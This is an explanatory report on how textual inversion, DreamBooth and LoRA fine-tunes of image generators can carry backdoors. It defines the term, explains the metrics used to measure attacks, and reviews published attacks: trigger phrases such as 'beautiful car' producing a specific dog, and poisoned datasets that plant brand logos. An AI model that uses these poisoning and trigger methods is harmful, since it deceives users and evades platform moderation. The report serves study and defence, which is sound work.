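# Textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA fine-tunes as carriers of backdoors in image generators

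## How image generators read prompts and learn new concepts

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, and the resulting base model can draw most things that captions mention often. It cannot draw a particular person's cat or imitate an illustrator whom hardly any captions name. Personalization adapts the base model to a new subject or style using a few example images, which takes minutes or hours on one graphics processor. Many people share the resulting files on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, where others download them to use with their own copy of the base model.

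The same methods can carry a backdoor, an undisclosed behaviour that someone deliberately puts in a model and that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. The trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt, and the content it produces is called the target. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that draws a Chow Chow dog when the prompt contains "beautiful car" and otherwise behaves normally. How a personalization method can create a backdoor depends on which parts of the image generator it changes and what those parts do.

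### From prompt to picture

The usual example is Stable Diffusion, a family of openly downloadable generators that first appeared in 2022. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues published the design behind it in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A prompt passes in turn through a tokenizer, a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder.

The tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or word pieces, and looks up the index number of each in a fixed vocabulary. It breaks unfamiliar strings into smaller pieces that the vocabulary contains, so they don't cause errors. For instance, "[V]" becomes three tokens, one for each character. Prompts also have a fixed length, so the code in Keras' *Teach StableDiffusion new concepts via Textual Inversion* pads every prompt to 77 tokens with an end-of-text marker.

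The text encoder first replaces each index number with an embedding, the vector of numbers that represents that token inside the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this vector has 768 entries. Further layers then adjust each vector based on its neighbours, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The encoder outputs a list of vectors, one for each position in the prompt.

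The denoising network generates the picture as a latent, a compressed version of it, because working on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues put the training time for the strongest pixel-based models then available at 150 to 1,000 days on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. Generation starts from a grid of random noise and typically takes a few dozen steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the grid and the sampling procedure removes some of it.

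The prompt enters this process through cross-attention, the layers through which its embeddings steer the image. Each location in the grid supplies a query, Q = W_Q·φ(z), where φ(z) is the network's current description of the image. Each position in the prompt supplies a key, K = W_K·τ(y), and a value, V = W_V·τ(y), where τ(y) is the text encoder's output. The layer then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

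where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each location matches each token, the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and every location receives the corresponding mixture of values. A patch that is turning into an ear can in this way draw mostly on the value of "dog". The three W's are ordinary weight matrices. Anyone who alters W_K or W_V alters what a word does to the picture.

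Finally, the image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. It never receives the prompt, and none of the three personalization methods changes it.

Training runs the other way round. The procedure takes a captioned image, compresses it into a latent, picks a random step t and a random noise pattern ε, and mixes in as much noise as belongs to that step. The network receives the noisy latent zₜ, the step number and the caption's embeddings c, and returns its estimate of the noise, ε̂(zₜ, t, c). The loss that Rombach and colleagues minimize is the average squared error of this estimate:

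L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

E is the average over images, captions, noise patterns and steps. Minimizing L trains the network to distinguish the noise from the picture, using the caption as a hint. When the latent is almost entirely noise, the caption carries nearly all the available information about the picture, so the network can lower its error only by linking words to visual content.

This loss does not check whether a caption describes its image. If someone pairs "dog" with photographs of backpacks during training, the model learns to associate the word with backpacks. Huang and colleagues built their attack on this kind of mismatch.

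### Textual inversion

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, which personalizes an image generator by learning only the embedding of a new token. The user invents a placeholder word and adds it to the vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of a word that roughly describes the subject, such as "cat" or "sculpture". The user supplies three to five images of the subject in varied poses and settings, and the training program pairs them with neutral captions of the form "A photo of" followed by the placeholder.

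From there the procedure is ordinary training with almost everything switched off. It looks for the vector v that makes

E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c(v))‖²

as small as possible, where c(v) is the text encoder's output for a caption in which v stands for the new word. The text encoder's layers, the denoising network and the decoder all stay frozen. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two V100 processors, with an earlier latent diffusion model than Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gives about one hour on a single V100. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and maintains Diffusers, a widely used software library for this kind of generator.)

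Textual inversion produces a file of about 3 KB, which holds one vector of 768 numbers at four bytes each, plus the name of the placeholder. Hugging Face's training script lets the user represent a complicated subject with several vectors, each of which adds another 3 KB. The extra vectors may not help much, because Gal and colleagues found that one vector reproduced a subject about as well as two or three did, and left the subject much easier to place in new scenes.

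Gal and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector tends to capture the general idea of a subject but does not capture precise shapes well. Because the denoising network stays frozen, the new word can only produce what the base model can already draw. Freezing the network also means that a prompt without the placeholder uses the same weights as before and, with the same starting noise, gives the same picture.

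### DreamBooth

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at almost the same time, instead retrains the image-generating network to tie an existing rare token to a subject. It also needs three to five images, all given the same caption, "a [identifier] [class noun]", for example "a [V] dog".

The identifier has to be a string that has little existing meaning in the model. Ruiz and colleagues found common English words such as "unique" a poor choice because training must first separate them from their existing meanings. Random characters such as "xxy5syt00" work little better, because the tokenizer may split them into single letters, which also have strong associations. They instead searched the vocabulary for rare tokens and used the short strings that these tokens spell.

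The class noun connects the subject to what the model has already learned. A model that has learned how dogs look from behind can draw this dog from behind, even if every example photograph shows its face. Ruiz and colleagues tested this on five subjects using DINO similarity, which compares generated and real images by the features extracted by DINO, a vision network trained without labels. The score was 0.744 with the correct class noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. Training the model on a backpack with the noun "can" sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks.

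Retraining the whole network on a few pictures has a cost. The network can gradually forget how to draw other members of the class, until "a dog" also returns the user's dog, an effect that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. Their remedy is the prior-preservation loss. Before training, the unmodified model generates up to about 1,000 pictures from the plain prompt "a dog", and training then mixes these with the user's photographs. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PersGuard*, write the combined loss in noise-prediction form:

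E [ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² + λ‖ε′ − ε̂(z′, t′, c′)‖² ]

The first term is the usual loss on the user's images with the caption "a [V] dog". In the second term, the noisy latent z′ comes from one of the model's own dog pictures, and c′ comes from the plain caption "a dog". This term penalizes changes in what the model generates for "a dog", and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The added term partly prevents the class from collapsing into the subject. Ruiz and colleagues measured how closely pictures of random class members resembled the specific subject, across 15 subjects, with a higher score indicating more collapse. The term lowered this score from 0.664 to 0.493, but it also slightly lowered the likeness of the intended subject, from 0.712 to 0.684. DreamBooth therefore disturbs neighbouring prompts even with the added term, whereas textual inversion does not.

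Ruiz and colleagues trained DreamBooth for about 1,000 steps, which took around five minutes on an A100, a faster processor than the V100. They recommend three to five images, but fewer can be enough, especially for subjects that the base model knows well. In a small test, one photograph of a corgi gave a DINO similarity of 0.798, against 0.876 for four. An unusual backpack reached only 0.494 with one photograph and 0.604 with four.

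DreamBooth produces a better likeness than textual inversion. Ruiz and colleagues asked 72 people to compare pictures from the two methods on Stable Diffusion. By majority vote, DreamBooth's picture showed the subject more faithfully in 68% of cases and textual inversion's in 22%, with the rest undecided. However, DreamBooth in its original form also produces a large file, called a checkpoint, that holds all the model's weights. The denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone has about 0.86 billion weights, or 3.4 GB at four bytes each.

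### LoRA adapters, scale factors and merging

Hu, Shen and colleagues developed low-rank adaptation in *LoRA* (2021) for language models, where the size of fine-tuned files had become a serious problem. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut one adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A developer called cloneofsimo was the first to try it on Stable Diffusion, according to Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)*. Synced's *Hugging Face releases LoRA scripts for efficient Stable Diffusion fine tuning* (2023) reports that by early 2023 the files could be about 3 MB, a thousandth of the size of the denoising network.

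The method leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and trains a correction to it. When the adapter is active, the layer uses

W + s·BA

where B and A are two thin matrices and s is a multiplier. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, which limits how complex the correction can be. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model initially behaves like the base model.

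In the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that work at the finest resolution, W_K turns a text vector of 768 numbers into a key of 320 numbers. It is a 320 by 768 matrix with 245,760 weights. At rank 4, B has 320 × 4 = 1,280 weights and A has 4 × 768 = 3,072, so LoRA trains 4,352 weights for this matrix, 1.8% of the number in W_K.

In the rank-4 example, each of A's four rows measures how far a text vector points in one direction, and the matching column of B adds a fixed pattern to the key in proportion. If training turns one of these directions toward the vector of a certain word, the correction is strong when that word is in the prompt and weak for most other text. It is rarely zero, so an adapter usually changes pictures a little even when the prompt doesn't mention its subject.

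DreamBooth specifies the training images, captions and loss, while LoRA determines which weights training may change and how the file stores them. Many users combine the two so they can train on a few images and get a small file. Users can also train LoRA adapters on a larger collection of captioned images. In an example from Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a training guide for Diffusers, this takes about five hours on a consumer graphics card with 11 GB of memory. The script adds adapters to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layers, and saves only the adapters' weights.

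*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual size of a shared LoRA adapter as 2 to 200 MB. An adapter's page on Civitai normally lists one or more activation words, which a user types to generate the advertised subject or style. The site and much of the literature call these "trigger words", which is confusing in a report on backdoors because the words are public and usually harmless.

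The page normally also recommends a scale factor, the multiplier a user sets to strengthen or weaken a loaded adapter. It forms part of s, together with a constant that the creator chose for training. At a scale factor of 0 the adapter has no effect, and at 1 it has its full trained strength. The correction to the weights is proportional to the scale factor, but the visible effect need not be, because the network contains many non-linear steps. For example, a subject may be absent at 0.3 and unmistakable at 0.6.

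Since an adapter is only a sum, a user can load several at once:

W + s₁·B₁A₁ + s₂·B₂A₂

The order of the two corrections makes no difference, but they change the same layers and may together produce a picture that neither adapter would produce alone. A user can also add an adapter to a base model other than the one its creator trained it on, if the matrices have the same shapes. Chen and colleagues describe this as common practice among the many community variants of Stable Diffusion.

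Merging combines the weights of several adapters or checkpoints into a single saved set. A program can compute W + s·BA once and save the result as a new checkpoint, which runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting s·BA restores W, but this requires the adapter file. Someone who downloads only the merged checkpoint cannot directly tell which part of a weight came from which source.

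Two adapters can also be combined into one larger adapter. Placing the columns of B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking the rows of A₁ and A₂ reproduces the sum of their corrections exactly, at a rank of r₁ + r₂. A more compact method adds the B's and the A's separately, but (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, two corrections that nobody trained. Whole checkpoints are usually merged by weighted average. If one checkpoint contains an adapter's correction and makes up 70% of the mixture, the correction has 70% of its original strength in the result. Chen and colleagues note that users often upload successful mixtures again, so a correction can spread well beyond its original file.

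### What people use in 2026

LoRA has become the standard among the three methods, whose papers are now four or five years old. The best count comes from *Beyond LoRA* (June 2026), for which Hugging Face sampled 10,000 checkpoints, including adapter files, from an image-generation site it does not name. The company identified 7,111 as LoRA adapters, 363 as LoCon and 11 as DoRA, two close relatives of LoRA. LoRA thus accounts for 71% of the sample and 95.0% of the files that Hugging Face could assign to a parameter-efficient method, which trains only a small number of weights.

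The post gives no separate figures for textual inversion or full DreamBooth checkpoints among the other 2,515 files. It also counts files rather than downloads, and a few popular checkpoints may well be downloaded more than thousands of little-used adapters combined.

Hugging Face doubts that LoRA owes its dominance to quality alone. In its benchmark, it fine-tuned FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, a recent base model, to generate a specific plush cat. LoRA reached a DINO similarity of 0.697 with 9.97 GB of memory. Orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates weight matrices instead of adding to them, reached 0.708 with 9.01 GB. The difference in likeness is small, and Hugging Face warns that such scores vary by chance. It says LoRA dominates because it came early and has the most tutorials and the widest software support. Some programs load only LoRA files, and Hugging Face's library can now convert several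 other kinds of adapter into that format.

The choice of base model varies much more. *Using diffusion models for generating synthetic training data* (Ciarella, 2026) explains how to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 with LoRA where real images, such as annotated brain scans, are scarce. *FLUX.2 Klein Multi LoRA V2*, a public demonstration by the user M3st3rJ4k3l, lets visitors apply any selection of LoRA styles to the larger FLUX.2 Klein 9B. In October, Sharma and Abid (2026) built a small prompt rewriter for Qwen-Image 2.1, described in *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself*. Hugging Face's LoRA guide still uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 as its worked example.

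The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX models use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, instead of the convolutional network in the older versions described above. They process text and image in joint attention layers, and they learn to predict a direction from noise toward the picture instead of the noise itself. LoRA carries over with little change because the attention layers still consist of query, key, value and output matrices. The example adapter in Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* has 4.67 million trainable weights, about 0.04% of the model's 11.9 billion.

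### How experiments measure a backdoor

Studies of backdoored image generators mostly report two rates and a few general scores of image quality. The attack success rate is the share of images generated from prompts with the trigger that show the target. If 180 of 200 such images show the target, the rate is 90%. A person, a classifier or a vision-language model judges whether each image shows the target, and any mistakes affect the measured rate. The rate also needs a baseline, because the unmodified base model can produce the target too. For example, if the target is a pair of sunglasses and the prompts describe beaches, some of the base model's images will include sunglasses. A high rate measured at one scale factor on one base model may not hold after a user changes either.

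The false activation rate, which Chen and colleagues call the error trigger rate, is the share of images generated without the trigger in which the target appears anyway. It indicates how likely ordinary users are to discover the backdoor by accident. The measured rate depends on the choice of prompts, since prompts that share a word with the trigger are a much harder test than unrelated ones. Small samples also leave the rate uncertain. If the target appears in none of 100 images, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, users of a popular adapter would regularly come across the backdoor by accident.

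FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of images. A recognition network called Inception turns every image into a vector of features, and the measure compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the collections are more alike. Researchers use FID to check that a modified model still draws well on ordinary prompts. Because it compares whole collections, it can easily miss a handful of strange images among thousands. It also does not measure whether an image matches its prompt, and it becomes unreliable for small samples. A model with a working backdoor can still have a good FID on prompts without the trigger.

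The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that map text and images into the same vector space, and the score is the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the picture's, which some studies multiply by 100. A variant compares two images. Both scores are insensitive to detail. Gal and colleagues warn that CLIP similarity is not very sensitive to shape, and Ruiz and colleagues note that it may fail to separate two different yellow clocks. Ruiz and colleagues also checked the image-to-image variant against human judgements of likeness and found a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.32 for DINO similarity. Neither is a good substitute for looking at the pictures. A backdoor that adds a small logo to a shirt may therefore barely change the CLIP score.

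Despite its name, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images, with 0 for identical images. It compares the features that a recognition network computes at each location, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Whether a high value is good depends on the comparison. Ruiz and colleagues used LPIPS between images from the same prompt to measure variety, so higher was better. A backdoor study can instead compare images that a clean model and a modified model generate from the same prompt and starting noise, where a low value means that the modification is hard to notice. LPIPS can rise sharply when a harmless change moves the subject to the other side of the frame, but only slightly when a small, offensive object appears in a corner.

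## When a personalized model counts as backdoored

Almost every LoRA adapter ties a word to an image because its creator trained it to. On the Hugging Face page for one adapter, the user Kriss-W tells visitors to type "Kriss" to get its subject. A backdoor relies on the same kind of link. Huang and colleagues create one by pairing a caption with the wrong pictures, such as "[V] dog" with photographs of a pink backpack.

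Whether a personalized model is backdoored depends partly on what its users know and what its maker intended. A mismatch between word and picture is a useful warning sign, but a model can have one without being backdoored. For example, an artist could publish a joke adapter that draws a backpack for "[V] dog" and explain the joke on its page. A backdoor can also exist without a mismatch, because a secret word for violent pictures could be a meaningless string, which does not conflict with any picture.

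### Three conditions

A personalized model contains a backdoor if it has a behaviour that is conditional, undisclosed and deliberate.

A behaviour is conditional if the target appears much more often with the trigger than without it:

P(target | trigger) ≫ P(target | no trigger)

If an adapter gives every picture a slight green tint, its attack success rate equals its false activation rate, so it has a hidden bias but no backdoor.

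In practice the difference is a matter of degree. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to produce hateful memes from harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". Twenty poisoned examples were enough in every case they tried, and five were enough in some. Other prompts began to produce the memes too, and the effect was stronger the closer their subject was to the chosen one. They reduced this leakage by keeping one related prompt harmless, which also protected some other prompts. For one meme, the increase in FID was 82% smaller than in the basic attack. A model that leaks still contains a backdoor, but its users are more likely to find it by accident.

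A behaviour is undisclosed if people cannot learn about it from the model's public description. Without this condition, Kriss-W's adapter would count as backdoored. Users can know about a behaviour even if they have trouble finding the exact word that activates it. In *any change to include the trigger in the filename?*, a Hugging Face user, ucren, complained of having to pick activation words out of a creator's samples because the file names did not include them, but ucren already knew what the adapters drew. A vague description such as "good for sportswear", however, does not disclose that the clothes will carry a particular company's logo.

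A behaviour is deliberate if someone meant the model to have it. If the model's description omits the behaviour, that person must also have wanted users not to know about it, so an oversight does not count. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms and attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise excludes flaws that arise without an attacker. If accidents counted, the term would cover a great many ordinary models. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with the training images. Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a trigger by pasting hats into training pictures of cats without changing the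 labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier toward "cat".

The hat and the tennis ball work in the same way, though only the hat was an attack. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the training data or the attack. Their experiments did not include image generators, but the argument probably applies to them, because they also learn whatever regularities their training images contain. Evidence of intent therefore has to come mostly from outside the weights, such as one account having uploaded several adapters that all favour the same brand.

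A hosting site can justify adding a warning label or removing a file on the first two conditions alone, without proof of intent, because users get the same unwanted picture whether or not someone planned it. Intent matters when the site decides whether to accuse or ban the uploader.

A backdoor does not have to be harmful. Some owners install hidden triggers to restrict the use of their own models, and these work like any other backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues define the related term "trojan" more narrowly, as a malicious modification that responds to "a signal from an attacker" and has a trigger that rarely occurs in normal use. That definition does not fit the "beautiful car" attack, in which the victim types the trigger and both words are common. Their definition of a backdoor poisoning attack fits better because it covers any behaviour that an adversary selects and ties to inputs with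 a particular pattern.

### Hard cases

The table applies the three conditions to eight cases.

| Case | Conditional | Undisclosed | Deliberate | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare token draws the dog it names | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Beautiful car" draws a dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An adapter openly made for sexual images | Usually | No | Yes | No |
| An adapter with a second, unadvertised keyword | Yes | Yes | Depends on why the page omits it | Only if the omission is intentional |
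| An adapter that adds a logo whenever the prompt mentions sport | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An accidental bias from narrow training images | Often | Yes | No | No |
| An innocent creator's training images contain a planted logo, which then appears for all kinds of prompts | No | Yes | Yes, by the supplier of the images | No |
| The same, but the logo appears mainly for one word | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the supplier of the images | Yes |

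In the first case, whether the adapter counts as backdoored depends as much on its page as on the file. If the creator deleted the activation word from the page and advertised the same adapter as a landscape style, it would contain a backdoor even though its weights had not changed. Likewise, "beautiful car" would just be an odd choice of activation word if the creator clearly disclosed it on the page.

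A landscape adapter is backdoored if its creator has secretly trained it to produce sexual images when a prompt contains a secret word. An adapter openly made for sexual images is not backdoored, though it may break a site's rules or the law. Its users get what its page describes, and moderators can recognize it from the description and preview pictures.

It is hard to tell from outside whether an unlisted second keyword is a backdoor, because the file could be identical whether the creator hid the keyword or forgot to list it. For example, a creator might train an adapter on a cartoon character in two costumes, each with its own word, and list only one. Forgetting the other word would be a documentation error, but leaving it out as a surprise for curious users would make it a backdoor, though a harmless one.

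The sport logo is also a difficult case because photographs of athletes often contain logos, so the rate at which it appears must be compared with the base model's rate. Chen and colleagues, who built adapters of this kind, point out that an attacker could dismiss the logo as a random artifact. A single picture cannot refute that, but a rate far above the base model's over several hundred pictures can rule out chance. Even then, the creator may have trained on sponsored sportswear without thinking about it.

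If someone trains an adapter on photographs of a cat taken only on a red sofa, and the sofa then appears in most generated pictures of the cat, that is an accidental bias. The sofa's appearance depends on the activation word, and the adapter's page does not mention it, but nobody planned it. If a furniture company had paid for the choice of photographs, the same adapter would contain a backdoor.

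### Poisoned images and an innocent creator

Someone can also exploit this tendency to learn repeated details by publishing training images for others to use. To demonstrate the effect, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, first fine-tuned SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that did not mention it. The model then drew the toy for plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". Since the captions did not indicate when the toy would appear, the model could reduce its training error by including the toy whatever the caption said.

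Jang and colleagues then replaced the toy with company logos. Their program looks for a spot in each picture where a logo would look natural, paints it there in the picture's style and leaves the caption unchanged. In their scenario, a company uploads the altered pictures as a high-quality dataset, and an unsuspecting user trains a model on them. They tested this with 3,000 images from a Midjourney collection and with 78 tarot cards. For each of eight invented logos, they trained LoRA adapters for SDXL and generated 100 images from new prompts that did not mention a logo.

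| Share of training images with the logo | Generated images with the logo, Midjourney set | Generated images with the logo, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

These rates come from an automatic logo detector. People who checked the images it flagged agreed with it 85% of the time. If that held for all flagged images, the 45% rate would fall to about 38%, although the detector may also have missed some logos. The poisoning barely affected how well pictures matched their prompts, with a CLIP score of 0.313 compared with 0.314 after training on the original Midjourney pictures. The attack also worked on FLUX, where the logo appeared in 23.9% and 33.9% of images after full poisoning.

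The logo can also spread to other models. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered pictures from a poisoned one, and the second model also produced the logo. When about half of the first model's pictures contained the logo, the result was similar to training on a dataset in which half the pictures were poisoned.

Silent Branding is undisclosed and deliberate, but it does not depend on anything in the prompt, so it is hidden advertising through poisoned data and not a backdoor. Loading the adapter does not count as a trigger, even though the logo appears only after the user loads it. Everything an adapter does requires loading it, so if loading counted, the first condition would exclude nothing. In Hugging Face's *Is there a trigger word?*, a discussion of an unrelated adapter, a user reports that loading the file is enough to get its effect. A second adapter can be a trigger,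 however, if the first one behaves normally until a user adds the second.

Jang and colleagues define backdoor attacks differently, as requiring access to a model's weights or to the software that runs it, whereas data poisoning requires only control of some training images. Their distinction concerns the attacker's access, and data poisoning can also produce a backdoor as defined here. In one variant of their experiment, they used the phrase "4K, high quality" as a trigger by putting it only in the captions of poisoned pictures. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the logo appeared in 45.5% of generated images, about as often as when all the pictures were poisoned and there was no trigger. When they instead added the logo only to pictures of backpacks, it appeared in 48.5% of generated images at a poisoning share of 5% and in 78.5% at a share of 25%.

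These variants do create backdoors. The supplier of the images intended the behaviour, even though the trainer passes it on unknowingly. An uploader's honesty and good reputation therefore don't prove that a file is clean. The phrase "4K, high quality" is a borderline trigger because many people add such words to most of their prompts. For them, the logo could appear almost as indiscriminately as in the original attack.

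### Who knows the trigger

Backdoors differ in whether the person who types the trigger knows what it does. In some cases, an unsuspecting user types a common word and gets a picture the attacker chose. The attacker wants this to happen often, so the trigger should be a word that many people, or members of a particular group, use. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to offend a religious community could choose a prompt about its traditional clothing. The user is the main victim, and a company that offers the model as a service may lose its customers' trust.

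Filters may not catch such pictures, because the harm can depend on who sees them. Wu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker does not flag Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that extremists have used as a hateful meme. Another classifier was over 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

In the other situation, someone who knows a secret trigger uses the file to get forbidden content. The attacker needs a trigger that nobody types by chance, and the person who types it is not deceived. The victims are the platform whose rules the file evades and any members of the public the pictures harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that a creator could sell the trigger to buyers of pornography, while ordinary users download the same adapter for its advertised style. They present this as a plausible motive and do not document such a sale.

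A secret key that unlocks sexual images adds little on a private computer, where its holder could load an openly sexual adapter instead. It is mainly useful on a platform that hosts files or generates images online under content rules. The harm to the platform depends on what it permits and how it checks files.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the idea of a secret key an exact form for classifiers with two possible answers, written as 1 and −1. One procedure trains a classifier h and also returns a key. Another uses the key to turn any input x into a nearly identical input x′ for which

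h(x′) = −h(x)

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants tiny changes to their applications, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval. In one of the paper's constructions, even someone who has seen several altered applications cannot work out how to alter a new one. A secret word in an image generator lacks this protection, because anyone who sees the prompt can copy the word, and buyers could resell it.

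The two situations also correspond to different goals in the guide by Vassilev and colleagues. The attack on an unsuspecting user fits an integrity violation, which makes a system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it is meant to produce. The secret key fits misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions imposed by the system's owner. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, and list only prompt injection under misuse. But they also describe a planted word that switches off a language model's restrictions on any request, and a secret key for forbidden pictures has much the same purpose.

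### Backdoors and malicious code

A model file can also contain malicious code, which attacks the user's computer rather than the generated images. The usual example is pickle, the default format for saving weights in the software library PyTorch. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. A malicious file could steal passwords or delete data before the user has typed a prompt. According to *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, pickle files were still a pervasive security problem in AI. The company offers a tool that lets a pickle file import only approved software.

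A behavioural backdoor needs no code of its own, because it is stored in weights that the image generator uses in the same calculations as any others. Formats such as safetensors, which store weights without executable code, prevent a file from running malicious code on the computer but preserve a behavioural backdoor exactly. A scanner can look for suspicious imports in a pickle file, but it cannot find a backdoor in an adapter the same way, because no single weight means "add a logo". Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that outsiders can often audit open-source software in a way that may not be possible for a model's weights. An attacker could also combine the two methods by using code that alters the weights as the model loads, so checking for malicious code cannot replace checking for hidden behaviour, or vice versa.

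## Textual inversion and DreamBooth trained on mismatched images

Huang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use personalization to plant a backdoor. They posted their paper in 2023 and presented it at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2024. Their attack changes ordinary personalization only by pairing a caption such as "[V] dog" with four to six photographs of something else, such as a particular drinks can. The loss, software and training settings can stay the same.

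Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training and uploads the model to a public site, but doesn't know what prompts people will later type. They wanted an attack that runs on one graphics processor and produces one specific object. Earlier backdoors in image generators could swap a dog for a cat, but not for a particular cat. Huang and colleagues argue that specific targets can do more harm, because a picture of a president is more controversial than a picture of an unspecified person. In one of their demonstrations, the phrase "young people" produces the face of Donald Trump.

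The attack behaves very differently depending on whether the attacker adds a new token to the vocabulary as the trigger or uses existing tokens. Huang and colleagues built the new-token attack with textual inversion and the existing-token attack with DreamBooth.

### "Beautiful car" as a new token

Suppose an attacker wants "beautiful car" to produce a particular Chow Chow. The vocabulary of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 49,408 entries, including "beautiful" and "car". The attacker adds "beautiful car" as one more entry. The tokenizer matches added entries before it splits the rest of a prompt, so "a photo of a beautiful car" now becomes five tokens instead of six.

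Training then proceeds as in any textual inversion. It pairs captions such as "a photo of a beautiful car" with the photographs of the Chow Chow, and the new token's vector comes to represent the dog.

The mismatch between the token's name and the images does not affect training, because the network never receives the ordinary vectors for "beautiful" or "car" from these captions. From the same starting point, training would produce the same vector if the attacker had spelled the token "my-chow-chow". The attack is ordinary textual inversion under a misleading name, which is a good reason to expect it to work.

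When a user later types "a photo of a beautiful car on a road", the tokenizer finds the added phrase "beautiful car" and the network draws the dog on a road. Prompts without the exact phrase never use the new vector. In "a beautiful red car", for example, "red" splits the phrase, so the tokenizer uses the ordinary tokens and the network draws a car. In the pictures that Huang and colleagues published, "beautiful", "car" and "dog" kept their usual effect when used separately.

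They also compared different trigger phrases. When they bound "[V]" alone to a particular can, "[V] car" produced cars with a texture like the can's, which might make a user suspicious. When they bound the phrase "[V] dog" to the can, "[V] can" did not produce that can, presumably because the tokenizer recognized only the complete phrase. They consider phrases made of ordinary words the stealthiest choice. In their examples, "beautiful teapot" produces a particular vase and "small nice cat" produces a toy duck.

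### The same phrase in DreamBooth

DreamBooth changes the denoising network, which all prompts share, so that "beautiful car" produces images of the dog. It adds nothing to the vocabulary, so "beautiful car" remains two tokens, each with a meaning the model learned from a huge number of captions.

The effect on other prompts is easiest to see in W_K, the cross-attention matrix that turns a text vector τ into a key. With plain gradient descent, one training step on τ changes the matrix by −η·g·τᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the key and η is the learning rate. The key of any other text vector τ′ then changes by

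−η·(τ·τ′)·g

The change is proportional to τ·τ′, the overlap between the two vectors. It is large for closely related words and zero only for vectors at right angles to τ. Textual inversion does not change W_K, so it does not have this side effect.

Some of the overlap arises because prompts begin with the same words, regardless of what they describe. Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so "a photo of a" has the same vectors in every prompt that begins with it. If the training captions also begin this way, part of the dog's appearance can become attached to those words and show up in images generated from prompts about something else.

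Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker trigger in DreamBooth to a conflict between two meanings. The phrase must stay close to the model's existing representation of a car while also coming to represent the dog, so the model sometimes draws a car and sometimes the dog. However, the basic DreamBooth loss does nothing to preserve the car meaning, which survives only because training starts from weights that contain it and stops early. An attacker who trains for longer should therefore get the dog more often, but would also disrupt a larger number of ordinary prompts.

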